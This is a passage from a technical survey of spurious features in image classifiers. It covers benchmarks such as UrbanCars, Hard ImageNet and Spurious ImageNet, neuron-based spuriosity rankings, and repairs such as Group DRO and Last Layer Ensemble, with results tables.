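With two classes this makes eight groups, which are equally common in the test set. Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images where both cues mislead, so it can't show which cue a repair has affected. Li and colleagues instead start from the in-distribution accuracy, an average weighted by the training shares. Writing $c$ for common and $u$ for uncommon, with the background first, it is

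$$A_{\text{ID}}=0.9025A_{cc}+0.0475A_{uc}+0.0475A_{cu}+0.0025A_{uu}$$

The background gap is $A_{uc}-A_{\text{ID}}$, the object gap is $A_{cu}-A_{\text{ID}}$, and the combined gap is $A_{uu}-A_{\text{ID}}$.

After standard training, a ResNet-50 had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points to 82.3% when only the background was misleading, and by 11.2 points to 86.4% when only the object was. When both were misleading, it fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. This drop is more than twice the sum of the other two because, when only one cue is misleading, the other still supports the right answer.

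### Fixing one shortcut at the expense of another

Li and colleagues found that many repairs narrowed one gap and widened another. They compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. The table lists in brackets the labels available for training and for choosing when to stop.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy (%) | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
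|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| Group DRO | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO (object labels) | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO (both) | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Group DRO reduced all three gaps when it had labels for both cues, but it lowered in-distribution accuracy by 6 points. With object labels alone, it almost closed the object gap and doubled the background gap. Background labels alone had the reverse effect. People who label a real data set are unlikely to think of every spurious feature, so having labels for only some of the cues is the more realistic case.

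Just Train Twice needs no group labels for training. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra weight on the images the first got wrong, assuming these are the minority images. On UrbanCars, the result depends on when the first stage stops. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the first network's answers matched the background 82.6% of the time and the second object 60.6%, so its mistakes tended to be on images with uncommon backgrounds. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and the method helped with the second object but made the background gap worse.

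A wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the network relies more on the other cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear classifier in which the core feature and each spurious feature add to or subtract from a margin:

$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{j\ \text{matching}}s_j-\sum_{j\ \text{misleading}}s_j$$

The classifier is right when $M>0$. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 3 and the second object 2. If only the background is misleading, the margin is $2-3+2=1$ and the classifier is right, because the object happens to offset the background. If training removes all reliance on the object, the margin falls to $2-3=-1$ and the classifier is wrong, although the background still contributes 3. When both cues mislead, the same change raises the margin from −3 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, removing reliance on another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though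 it can lower the accuracy of other groups.

Group DRO with object labels fits this pattern, since its combined gap shrank while its background gap grew. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, doesn't fit it. Its combined gap grew to −86.5, so it probably did make the network rely more on backgrounds.

Alavi also pasted birds onto photographed scenes, added a watermark as a second cue, and trained on images with one or both cues randomised. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on images where only the background was misleading from 91.9% to 86.2%, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%. Randomising both cues raised it to 98.2%. In Alavi's new tests on UrbanCars, Just Train Twice closed the background gap but widened the object gap to −16.4. Its worst-group accuracy was still 71.2%, compared with 20.0% for standard training.

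The trade-off is less clear on ImageNet itself. Li and colleagues refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 with various repairs and compared each result with a standard refit. Adding stylised images increased the carton gap from +30 to +36 and the background gap on ImageNet-9 from 5.2 to 5.7 points. The carton increase amounts to three photographs, and standard refitting had already moved that gap from +40 to +30, so changes of this size may have little to do with the repair. Some pretrained models show a larger effect. A ViT-B pretrained with SWAG on 3.6 billion images, with only its last layer fitted on ImageNet, had a much smaller accuracy drop on artistic renditions than the same architecture trained on ImageNet (19.8 against 50.4 points), but its background gap was nearly twice as large (10.4 against 5.4).

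### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own repair, Last Layer Ensemble, requires a list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images. For ImageNet, they made three altered versions of the training images, with added watermarks, changed textures or swapped backgrounds. On top of fixed features, they fitted one last layer to each version and another to the original images. An additional layer estimates which kind of alteration $d$ an image has, and those probabilities weight the class scores $z_d$:

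$$z(x)=\sum_d P(d\mid x)\,z_d(x)$$

The separate layers keep one alteration from interfering with another, as style transfer can do by making a watermark stand out.

| ResNet-50, last layer refitted | Standard | Last Layer Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 76.39 | 76.25 |
| Watermark gap | −25.4 | −6.2 |
| Carton gap | +30 | +10 |
| Drop on Stylized-ImageNet | 69.4 | 61.0 |
| Drop on artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 56.2 | 54.9 |
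| Background gap on ImageNet-9 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.14 points here, and by 0.04 and 0.11 points for two vision transformers. On UrbanCars, in-distribution accuracy fell from 97.6% to 96.7%, while the gaps shrank to −2.1, −2.7 and −5.9 points.

These are good results with very little loss of accuracy, but most of the tests use the same kinds of edits as the training images. On ImageNet-R, which doesn't use those edits, the improvement was only 1.3 points. A single last layer fitted to all the altered images together also reduced the watermark gap to −6.7, so the separate layers contributed little to that gain. The separate layers helped more with cartons, where the single layer's gap was +18.

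The method also can't address a shortcut that nobody has listed. Alavi ran an experiment with eight artificial cues in pictures of cats and dogs. Randomising four of the cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

### Vision-language models on UrbanCars

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 CLIP-type models on UrbanCars. They didn't train the models on UrbanCars, so any association between cars and backgrounds came from the models' original training data. Each model compared each image with descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car".

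The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were no better on the worst UrbanCars group. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse by 4.2 points on average. But it did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, which is better evidence that size has no consistent effect than that it does harm. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2%.

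How the training data were selected seems to matter more. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, averaged 78.7% on the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The two averages come from different sets of models, though Sarridis and colleagues attribute the difference to filtering alone. The prompts may also account for some errors. The country class includes vans, but its prompts mention only trucks, jeeps and pickups, so a model could misclassify a van for reasons unrelated to the street behind it.

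### Traces of the camera

Some spurious features are practically invisible. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) showed that the representations of pretrained networks contain information about the camera and about processing such as JPEG compression. These traces influence which images a network treats as similar.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) traces this to correlations in the training data. In LAION, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, the association between class and JPEG settings is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

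To find out whether correlations between JPEG settings and class matter, researchers recompressed the ImageNet training set with 22 combinations of settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied how often images received their class's settings and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. They then classified test images by their nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. In one condition, images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG settings, and in the other, images of the wrong classes did. The stronger the correlation in training, the more accuracy differed between the two conditions. Strong correlations also lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The network trained on unaltered ImageNet was only mildly sensitive to JPEG settings, as one would expect given their weak association with class in that dataset.

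Networks trained with stronger JPEG correlations also became better at encoding resizing and camera make, and a correction fitted only to JPEG settings reduced sensitivity to other traces. Stojnić and colleagues say that this contradicts the trade-off Li and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if compression, resizing and cameras leave overlapping traces in fine pixel detail, because one correction can then weaken several of them. A street and a fire hydrant do not overlap in this way, so a correction for one need not weaken reliance on the other.

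Training with random color changes, blur and grayscale conversion reduced sensitivity to both camera and processing traces. It also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R from 34.5% to 37.7% and on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. These alterations make color a less reliable clue, so the gains can't be attributed to reduced sensitivity to camera traces alone.

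## Ranking each class's images by how much of the spurious cue they show

Last Layer Ensemble requires a list of shortcuts, and researchers at the University of Maryland developed a way to make one from a trained network. They asked people what individual neurons respond to, then used those neurons to sort unedited photographs. Singla and Feizi devised the labeling procedure for Salient ImageNet in 2021. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended it to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, and Wang and colleagues used the labels to rank images.

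### Labeling neurons

The features $\phi(x)$ of a ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers, each the output, or activation, of one neuron. It is hard to tell what a neuron in an ordinary network responds to, so Singla and Feizi used an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training changes each image slightly to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed image. The network is less accurate on ordinary photographs, but many of its neurons respond to patterns that people can recognise.

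Nobody could inspect 2,048 neurons for every class. Let $\bar r_j(c)$ be the average activation of neuron $j$ over the training images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $w_{c,j}$ the weight that connects the neuron to the score for that class. The neuron's importance is

$$I_{c,j}=\bar r_j(c)\,w_{c,j}$$

which is the amount it adds to the class score on average. Singla and Feizi kept the five most important neurons per class. An earlier method had picked neurons whose activation was related to the network's mistakes. That method can miss a spurious feature in a class where the network makes no mistakes, because the feature always leads to the right answer.

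For each pair of class and neuron, paid workers saw a description of the class and the five images that activated the neuron most, with heat maps of the pixels responsible. Heat maps can be ambiguous (one covered both a cougar and some wires), so the workers also saw copies of the images altered to increase the activation. In the cougar example, this exaggerated the wires. The workers then chose whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pair, which counted as spurious if at least three chose a separate object or the background.

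| | First round (2021) | All classes (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 |
| Labeled pairs | 1,160 | 5,000 |
| Spurious pairs | 160 | 630 |
| Classes with at least one spurious neuron | 93 | 357 |
| Classes with five spurious neurons | 3 | 15 |

The other 643 classes may well have spurious features too. Workers judged only five neurons per class, and in the first round they found more spurious neurons among those ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher. Some votes were also close. One neuron for *Alpine ibex*, a wild goat, appears to respond to mountains, but two of the five workers thought it responded to the animal.

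To check whether an ordinary network uses the labeled features, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the regions that the heat maps highlight. A standard ResNet-50 had 95.4% accuracy on *drake*, the class for male ducks. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Few classes show such a large gap. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature, but this count compares the most damaging spurious feature in each class with the least damaging core one.

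### From neurons to a ranking

Wang and colleagues used the spurious neurons as detectors. Let $S(c)$ be the set of neurons labeled spurious for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ the activation of neuron $i$ on image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the class. The image's score, which they call its spuriosity, is

$$s_c(x)=\frac{1}{|S(c)|}\sum_{i\in S(c)}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}$$

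Suppose *otter* had two spurious neurons, one for rippling water and one for wet rocks. The water neuron has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and the rock neuron has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A photograph of a swimming otter activates them at 1.6 and 0.9, which is 2 and 1 standard deviations above the mean, so its score is the average, 1.5. An otter on grass activates them at 0.2 and 0.3, which is 1.5 and 1 standard deviations below the mean, so its score is −1.25. Without dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_{ic}$, a neuron with a wide range would dominate the average.

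The top-ranked otter photographs show plenty of water, while the bottom-ranked ones show otters on land. The cue is a human hand for *rhinoceros beetle* and a flame in the dark for *lighter*. The bottom-ranked lighters are often easier to see than the top-ranked ones.

The ranking assumes that a neuron responds to the same thing throughout a class. To check this, Singla and colleagues had workers compare heat maps sampled from the 260 training images in a class that most activated the neuron, about a fifth of the class. The workers confirmed a single pattern for 96.5% of the core class-neuron pairs but only 86.8% of the spurious ones, so about one spurious pair in eight may not track a single cue. The evidence that the lowest-ranked images lack the cue comes mostly from looking at examples.

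Waterbirds offers a better check because its spurious feature is known in advance. Wang and colleagues kept the features of the adversarially trained ImageNet network and trained only a new last layer for the bird task. Some of the important neurons focused entirely on the background, and the images that activated them least had the opposite background. On CelebA, neurons that mattered for hair color focused on faces, and the people in the top and bottom images differed in race. Wang and colleagues believe nobody had reported this correlation before. Singla and Feizi had expected their method to miss features with no particular location in the image, such as race, so it did better here than they predicted.

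### Gaps in 89 models

Wang and colleagues used the ranking to measure the spurious gap without new photographs. For each of the 357 classes, they compared accuracy on the 10 highest-ranked and 10 lowest-ranked of the 50 validation images. They tested 89 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, adversarially trained networks and several versions of CLIP. Every model did worse on the low-ranked images, by 10 to 30 points.

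With only 10 images in each set, a single class's gap can have a standard error of 20 points, but the average gap over 357 classes has a standard error of about 1 point.

Models that were more accurate on one set of images tended to be more accurate on the other. Wang and colleagues fitted a line to this relation and looked for models that departed from it. Zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet labels, did better on low-ranked images than the line predicted, while adversarially trained networks did worse. (The paper's introduction reverses these two results.) CLIP lost much of this advantage when the researchers trained a final layer on top of it using ImageNet, and photographs of animals in unusual surroundings have since provided contrary evidence.

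CLIP had ranked differently in noise tests. When Singla and colleagues added noise to core and non-core regions and compared 42 models, zero-shot CLIP transformers were the least sensitive to core regions relative to the rest of the image. Models differ in how well they tolerate noise, partly because some are trained on noisy images. Singla and colleagues tried to correct for this, but Wang and colleagues argue that noise tests still can't support comparisons between very different models. Natural photographs are a more realistic test, but neither ranking of models deserves much confidence when two measures from the same research group put CLIP at opposite ends.

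### Does the data matter more than the training?

Wang and colleagues also compared the models class by class, correlating the 357 class gaps for each pair of models. The correlation averaged 0.69, so if one model needs water to recognise otters, another probably does too. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large across classes as across models. They conclude that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on how it was trained.

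This is plausible, but the experiment varied the models' architectures and training methods while nearly all of them learned from ImageNet. CLIP is the main exception, and zero-shot CLIP's gaps correlated least with those of other models. That fits the conclusion, although CLIP was also trained with a different method from the rest.

Part of the correlation may come from the test images, because every model was tested on the same 20 photographs per class. If three of the ten low-ranked otter photographs happen to be blurred, every model's otter gap will be larger, and the gaps will be similar across models even if none of them relies on water as a cue. The comparison of variances has a similar weakness, because a class's gap is based on 20 images and a model's on 7,140.

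A second experiment is less open to this objection because it compares each image with an altered copy of itself. Wang and colleagues removed the color, blurred the texture or broke up the shape of the regions that activate each of the 5,000 labeled features. They measured how much accuracy this took from a ResNet-50 and from DeiT, a vision transformer of about the same size. The two networks' losses had a correlation of 0.72. This shows that the training method has little effect on which features a model uses, but because both networks learned from ImageNet, it doesn't show how much other data would change those features.

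### Tuning on the lowest-ranked images

The same ranking can be applied to the training set to find the rare photographs needed to repair a classifier. Wang and colleagues took the 100 lowest-ranked training images for each of the 357 classes, 35,700 in all, and continued training the last layer of five ImageNet models on them. Unlike the last-layer retraining described earlier, this method starts from the existing layer and uses only minority images. Training for too long would overfit the layer to unusual photographs, so they stopped as soon as the spurious gap fell below 5 points.

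The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. The tuning took minutes on one GPU because the images had to pass through the full network only once.

As a control, the researchers tuned the same layers on 100 random images from each of the 357 classes. This did not close the gap, so extra training on those classes is not enough and the choice of images matters. Another comparison used 100 images per class that the original model had misclassified, the same idea as in Just Train Twice. It reduced the gap a little more than random images did, but far less than low-ranked images, and it lowered overall accuracy much more. Misclassified images include many with wrong labels or other defects, so training on them can teach the model errors.

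The final gap of under 5 points is partly due to the stopping rule. Tuning on the selected images could reach that gap with only a modest loss of overall accuracy, while tuning on random images couldn't, and this contrast is more informative than the size of the gap. The method also has the advantage of using unedited images, unlike most of the repairs in the previous two sections. But the same neurons were used to select the training images and rank the test images, so the experiment provides little evidence about spurious features that those neurons miss. And because overall accuracy fell as the gap closed, some of the improvement probably came from lower accuracy on high-ranked images.

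Singla and colleagues had used the labels for a different repair, core risk minimization. They trained a ResNet-50 with noise outside the core regions in half of the batches, and added a penalty when pixels outside those regions strongly affected the loss. Accuracy with noise outside the core regions rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, and accuracy on clean images rose from 74.4% to 75.0%. The larger gain may partly reflect tolerance of noise, because the model was trained on the same kind of noise.

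### When the cue lowers accuracy

Classifiers usually do worse when the spurious feature is missing, but the reverse is true for *car wheel*, whose spurious feature is the metal body of a car. The models were on average 54.2 points less accurate on the top-ranked car wheels than on the bottom-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues found negative gaps, meaning lower accuracy on the top-ranked images, in 15.7% of the 357 classes, or about 56.

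The car body is evidence for *car wheel*, but it is stronger evidence for classes such as *sports car*. Suppose a wheel adds 4 to the score for *car wheel* and 2 to the score for *sports car*, while a car body adds 1 and 4. For a photograph of a wheel alone, the scores are 4 and 2, and the classifier correctly predicts *car wheel*. With the rest of the car in view, the scores are 5 and 6, so the spurious feature causes the classifier to predict *sports car* even though it also raises the score for *car wheel*.

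Such collisions are possible for most of the spurious features in the list, since 63.8% of them are core for some other class. Mountains, for example, are spurious for *ibex*, *marmot* and *ski* but core for *valley* and *volcano*. Some of the resulting errors are debatable, because many top-ranked photographs in classes with negative gaps contain several objects.

Negative gaps also offset positive ones when gaps are averaged across classes. A class with a gap of +30 points and another with −30 average to zero, although the classifier depends on context in both. The average gap of 10 to 30 points therefore understates how much a cue's presence changes accuracy, and a model whose average gap has fallen below 5 points after tuning may still have large gaps in individual classes.

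### Hard ImageNet

In 15 classes, workers labeled all five neurons as spurious. In *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi made a separate data set of these classes, which include *ski*, *snorkel*, *hockey puck*, *seat belt*, *howler monkey* and the keyboard space bar. It has 19,097 training and 750 validation images, and paid workers outlined the object in each. The researchers compared it with RIVAL10, which draws on 20 more typical ImageNet classes.

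Moayeri and colleagues used the outlines to remove the object by painting it grey, painting a grey rectangle over it, or covering it with a neighbouring piece of background. DeiT still chose the original label from all 1,000 classes more than half the time under each treatment, several times the rate for the comparison classes. Adding noise to the background also often lowered accuracy more than adding noise to the object did.

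The objects in these classes tend to be small and away from the centre. The usual preparation of a test image cuts off its edges, which removes the object entirely from some Hard ImageNet photographs. In the comparison set, it never removes more than 25% of an object. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that small, off-centre objects lead networks to rely on the surroundings. For howler monkeys and baseball players, which are larger and more central, they suggest instead that dense foliage and a uniform playing field are very easy to recognise.

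They also ranked each class's training images, this time by averaging each image's ranks on the five neurons rather than its standardised activations. This limits the influence of one extreme activation. Low-ranked images of skis lack snow and skiers, and low-ranked images of snorkels lack people and water. A standard ResNet-50 was much less accurate on the low-ranked images. The highest-ranked howler monkeys were all photographed from below, so the camera angle may be a cue as well.

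To test whether the ranking helps repair a classifier, Moayeri and colleagues fitted a last layer for the 15 classes on the 100 highest-ranked and 100 lowest-ranked images of each class. The table compares this layer with one fitted in the standard way. All figures are accuracies in percent, and lower is better in the three columns with the object removed.

| Network and last layer | Unaltered | Object grey | Rectangle grey | Rectangle filled with background |
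|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, standard | 96.8 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| DeiT, balanced | 96.7 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 94.3 | 75.9 | 69.4 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-50, balanced | 94.4 | 73.5 | 67.5 | 66.7 |

Balanced retraining barely reduced accuracy on unaltered images, but it had little benefit. The retrained networks still predicted the missing object in 67% to 81% of cases, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Moayeri and colleagues say that this repair and core risk minimization improve every measure in their benchmark, but that overstates the results. Balanced retraining made the ResNet-50 less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise in the background, when the aim was to make it more sensitive.

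High accuracy on images without the object is also not always a fault. If a network must assign a snowy slope to one of 15 classes, *ski* is a reasonable answer, whether or not the network would use the skis when they are visible. DeiT's predictions are better evidence of a fault because it chose among 1,000 classes.

### Small objects and backgrounds

Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested the suggestion that small, off-centre objects make classifiers rely more on the surroundings. They removed the labeled objects from ImageNet's validation images, filled the holes with plausible background, and measured how often ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, still predicted the original label for each class. ConvNeXt kept the original label more often for classes with small or off-centre objects, as Moayeri and colleagues would predict, but the correlation was weak.

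They also pasted each object back at three sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own filled-in background or on one from another class. These are the results, in percent, for a standard ResNet-50, which has 76.1% accuracy on ordinary validation images.

| Object's share of the image | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
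|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 38.6 | 32.5 | 8.7 | 7.0 |
| 9/64 | 56.5 | 52.5 | 28.4 | 27.4 |
| 1/4 | 65.9 | 64.2 | 46.6 | 46.6 |

Small objects are harder to recognise on any background because they contain less detail, so the effect of context has to be measured by comparing the two backgrounds at the same object size. For centred objects, the wrong background lowers accuracy by 19 points when the object fills a quarter of the image and by 30 points when it fills a sixteenth. Position matters much less, making a difference of at most 6 points for this network. Moayeri and colleagues were therefore right about size, but the evidence on position is weak.

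Retraining the last layer added little accuracy on the hardest images, which show objects at the two smaller sizes on backgrounds from other classes. The original ImageNet network had 16.5% accuracy on these images. Fine-tuning the whole network on a set in which 20% of the images came from the harder groups raised this to 57.6%. Refitting the last layer on equal numbers of images from all groups then raised it to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy on the easiest images from 74.8% to 72.5%. Most of the improvement on the hardest images therefore came from fine-tuning. As in other tests with pasted images, some of it may have come simply from training on images made this way.

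### Ranking with an object detector

Salient ImageNet's labels leave nearly two-thirds of the classes without a known cue. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 and an object detector in place of Salient ImageNet's neurons and workers. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and the detector scores every image for each of them. For each suggested cue, the highest-scoring images form one group and the lowest-scoring images form the other. People who checked a sample of the detector's results on ImageNet agreed with 90% of them.

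Hosseini and colleagues used these rankings to test multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. They asked each model whether the object was in the picture, using three wordings of the question. The table gives the percentage of correct "yes" answers on Hard ImageNet, with 50 images per group and class.

| Model | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99.3 | 93.4 |
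| Qwen3.5 | 98.0 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 82.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 96.0 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 93.1 | 78.1 |

The gaps run from 5.9 to 15.0 points. Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has a gap of nearly 10 points, so the problem persists in models newer than the classifiers in which the Maryland researchers first measured it. These gaps can't be compared with those of the 89 models, because answering yes or no about a named object is easier than picking one of 1,000 classes.

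For each model and class, Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap. Picking the largest of many noisy gaps biases the reported gap upward, although their comparison with a random baseline indicates that chance doesn't explain the gaps. Because the cue can differ between models, they warn against using the reported gaps to rank models.

Hosseini and colleagues tried prompts that told the models to ignore misleading backgrounds, and even prompts that named the strongest cue for the class, but these helped little and substantial gaps remained. They then left out the language model and fitted linear classifiers to the output of the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. The average gap was about 6 points, similar to Qwen2-VL's, so at least part of the dependence on context arises before the model processes any text.

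## Photographs that contain the cue but not the object

Most of the tests so far keep the object in view and vary its surroundings. For *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) instead collected photographs that show a cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird, and checked whether classifiers still predicted the object. Moayeri and colleagues had painted objects out of photographs for Hard ImageNet, but this can leave the object's outline behind or hide much of the scene. Using unedited photographs avoids both problems.

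### Harmful spurious features

Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if the feature alone makes the classifier predict a class for images that contain no object of that class. Water that only makes a classifier more confident about an otter in the image is spurious but not harmful in this sense.

Harmful features come in two types, and one feature can be both:

- In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts $c$ for images in $A$ that lie outside $O_c$. It labels a bird feeder *hummingbird* when no bird is there.
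- A spurious shared feature appears with two classes but more often with one of them. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the classifier labels many fountains *fireboat*.

The bird feeder belongs to both types. Parts of it imitate flowers, which also appear in photographs of bees. Classifiers labeled some photographs of bees on a feeder as *hummingbird*, even though ImageNet has a *bee* class.

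A feeder is visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. Most hummingbirds appear without a feeder, whereas otters usually appear with water. But no other class's training images contain feeders, so labeling every image with a feeder as a hummingbird causes no training errors.

### Class-wise neural PCA

The neuron rankings described earlier start from the neurons that add most to a class score on average. A cue found in 15% of a class's images may add little to that average. Neuhaus and colleagues instead used principal component analysis (PCA) to look for directions in which the images of a class differ from one another.

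They first multiply each of the network's last-layer features by its weight for the class:

$$\psi_c(x)=w_c\odot\phi(x),\qquad f_c(x)=\sum_j\psi_{c,j}(x)+b_c$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $f_c$ is the class score and $b_c$ is a constant. Each entry of $\psi_c(x)$ is the amount one neuron adds to the score. With $\bar\psi_c$ for the average over the class's training images, the next step is to compute the covariance matrix (up to a constant factor)

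$$\Sigma_c=\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\psi_c(x_i)-\bar\psi_c\big)\big(\psi_c(x_i)-\bar\psi_c\big)^\top$$

Its eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The contribution of direction $l$ to the class score is

$$\alpha_l(x)=\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\langle\psi_c(x)-\bar\psi_c,\;v_l\rangle$$

The second factor is the image's distance from the class average along that direction. The first is the sum of the direction's entries, which converts the distance into points of class score. Adding up all the contributions recovers the score exactly:

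$$f_c(x)=\sum_l\alpha_l(x)+\langle\mathbf 1,\bar\psi_c\rangle+b_c$$

The last two terms are the same for every image.

Suppose a network has only two neurons, which add 3 and 1 to the hummingbird score on average but 6 and 5 for a certain photograph. The photograph's score is then $3+4=7$ points above average. If the first direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the photograph's distance from the average along it is $0.6\times3+0.8\times4=5$. The direction's entries sum to 1.4, so it contributes $5\times1.4=7$ points. The distance along the second direction, $(0.8,-0.6)$, is zero. If the first direction tracks feeders, the whole 7-point rise comes from the feeder.

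### Labeling the directions

Like the Maryland group, Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each direction, they started from a plain grey image and changed it within a fixed limit to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. For one hummingbird direction, this produced a picture of a feeder with no bird. The Maryland group had altered photographs that already contained the cue, which shows less clearly whether the cue would appear if it weren't already in the image. With an ordinary network, the same procedure would produce meaningless noise.

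They generated such images for the 128 directions with the most variance in each class, then kept the ten whose images gave the class the highest probability. For each of these directions, a machine learning researcher inspected the generated image, the five training images with the largest contribution, and heat maps. A direction counted as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. The inspection took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all.

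The researcher marked 337 directions. A second person reviewed them and removed those on which the two disagreed, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes (233 in the preprint). Nobody rechecked the directions that the first person had passed over, so the review could catch features marked by mistake but not ones that were missed.

Salient ImageNet lists more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes, but its criteria are weaker. It lists none for hummingbirds, freight cars (whose cue is graffiti) or koalas (whose cue is eucalyptus leaves). One reason for these gaps is that several neurons can respond to the same thing. For *groom*, four of the five neurons had nearly identical top images, but the workers labeled three of them spurious and one core by majority vote. PCA on the same network found separate directions for brides, ceiling lights and trees, because perpendicular directions overlap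 less.

### Spurious ImageNet

To find photographs of cues alone, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million images of OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$. They selected 100 features, each from a different class, and collected 75 of these images for each feature. Two people had to agree that an image showed the feature and not the object. At least two of four networks, the adversarially trained one and three ordinary ones, also had to predict the feature's class. The resulting data set, Spurious ImageNet, contains 7,500 images.

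Since the selection favors photographs that classifiers get wrong, the data set can't show how often a classifier mistakes a feeder for a hummingbird. The researchers also collected ten photographs each of feeders, canalside buildings and American flags without using any network to filter them. The adversarially trained network classified six of the feeders as hummingbirds, eight of the building scenes as gondolas and seven of the flags as flagpoles. Thirty photographs are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the errors aren't just a product of the selection.

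*Gondola* was also among the classes that ConvNeXt kept predicting when Fatima and colleagues removed the objects, along with *snorkel*, *canoe* and *volleyball*.

The measure of dependence compares the 75 cue photographs $U_c$ with the class's 50 validation photographs $V_c$. Writing $p_c(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, and ignoring ties, it is

$$\text{AUC}_c=\frac{1}{|V_c||U_c|}\sum_{x\in V_c}\sum_{x'\in U_c}\mathbf 1[p_c(x)>p_c(x')]$$

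The AUC is the share of the 3,750 pairs in which the photograph from the class gets the higher probability. The same number can be computed as an area under a curve, which gives the measure its name. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The mAUC is the mean AUC over the 100 classes.

In the following table, ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and VOLO is another vision transformer.

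| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy (%) | mAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8 | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1 | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1 | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0 | 0.917 |
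| ViT-L, CLIP | LAION, then ImageNet | 88.2 | 0.912 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | Not reported | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k only | Not reported | 0.931 |

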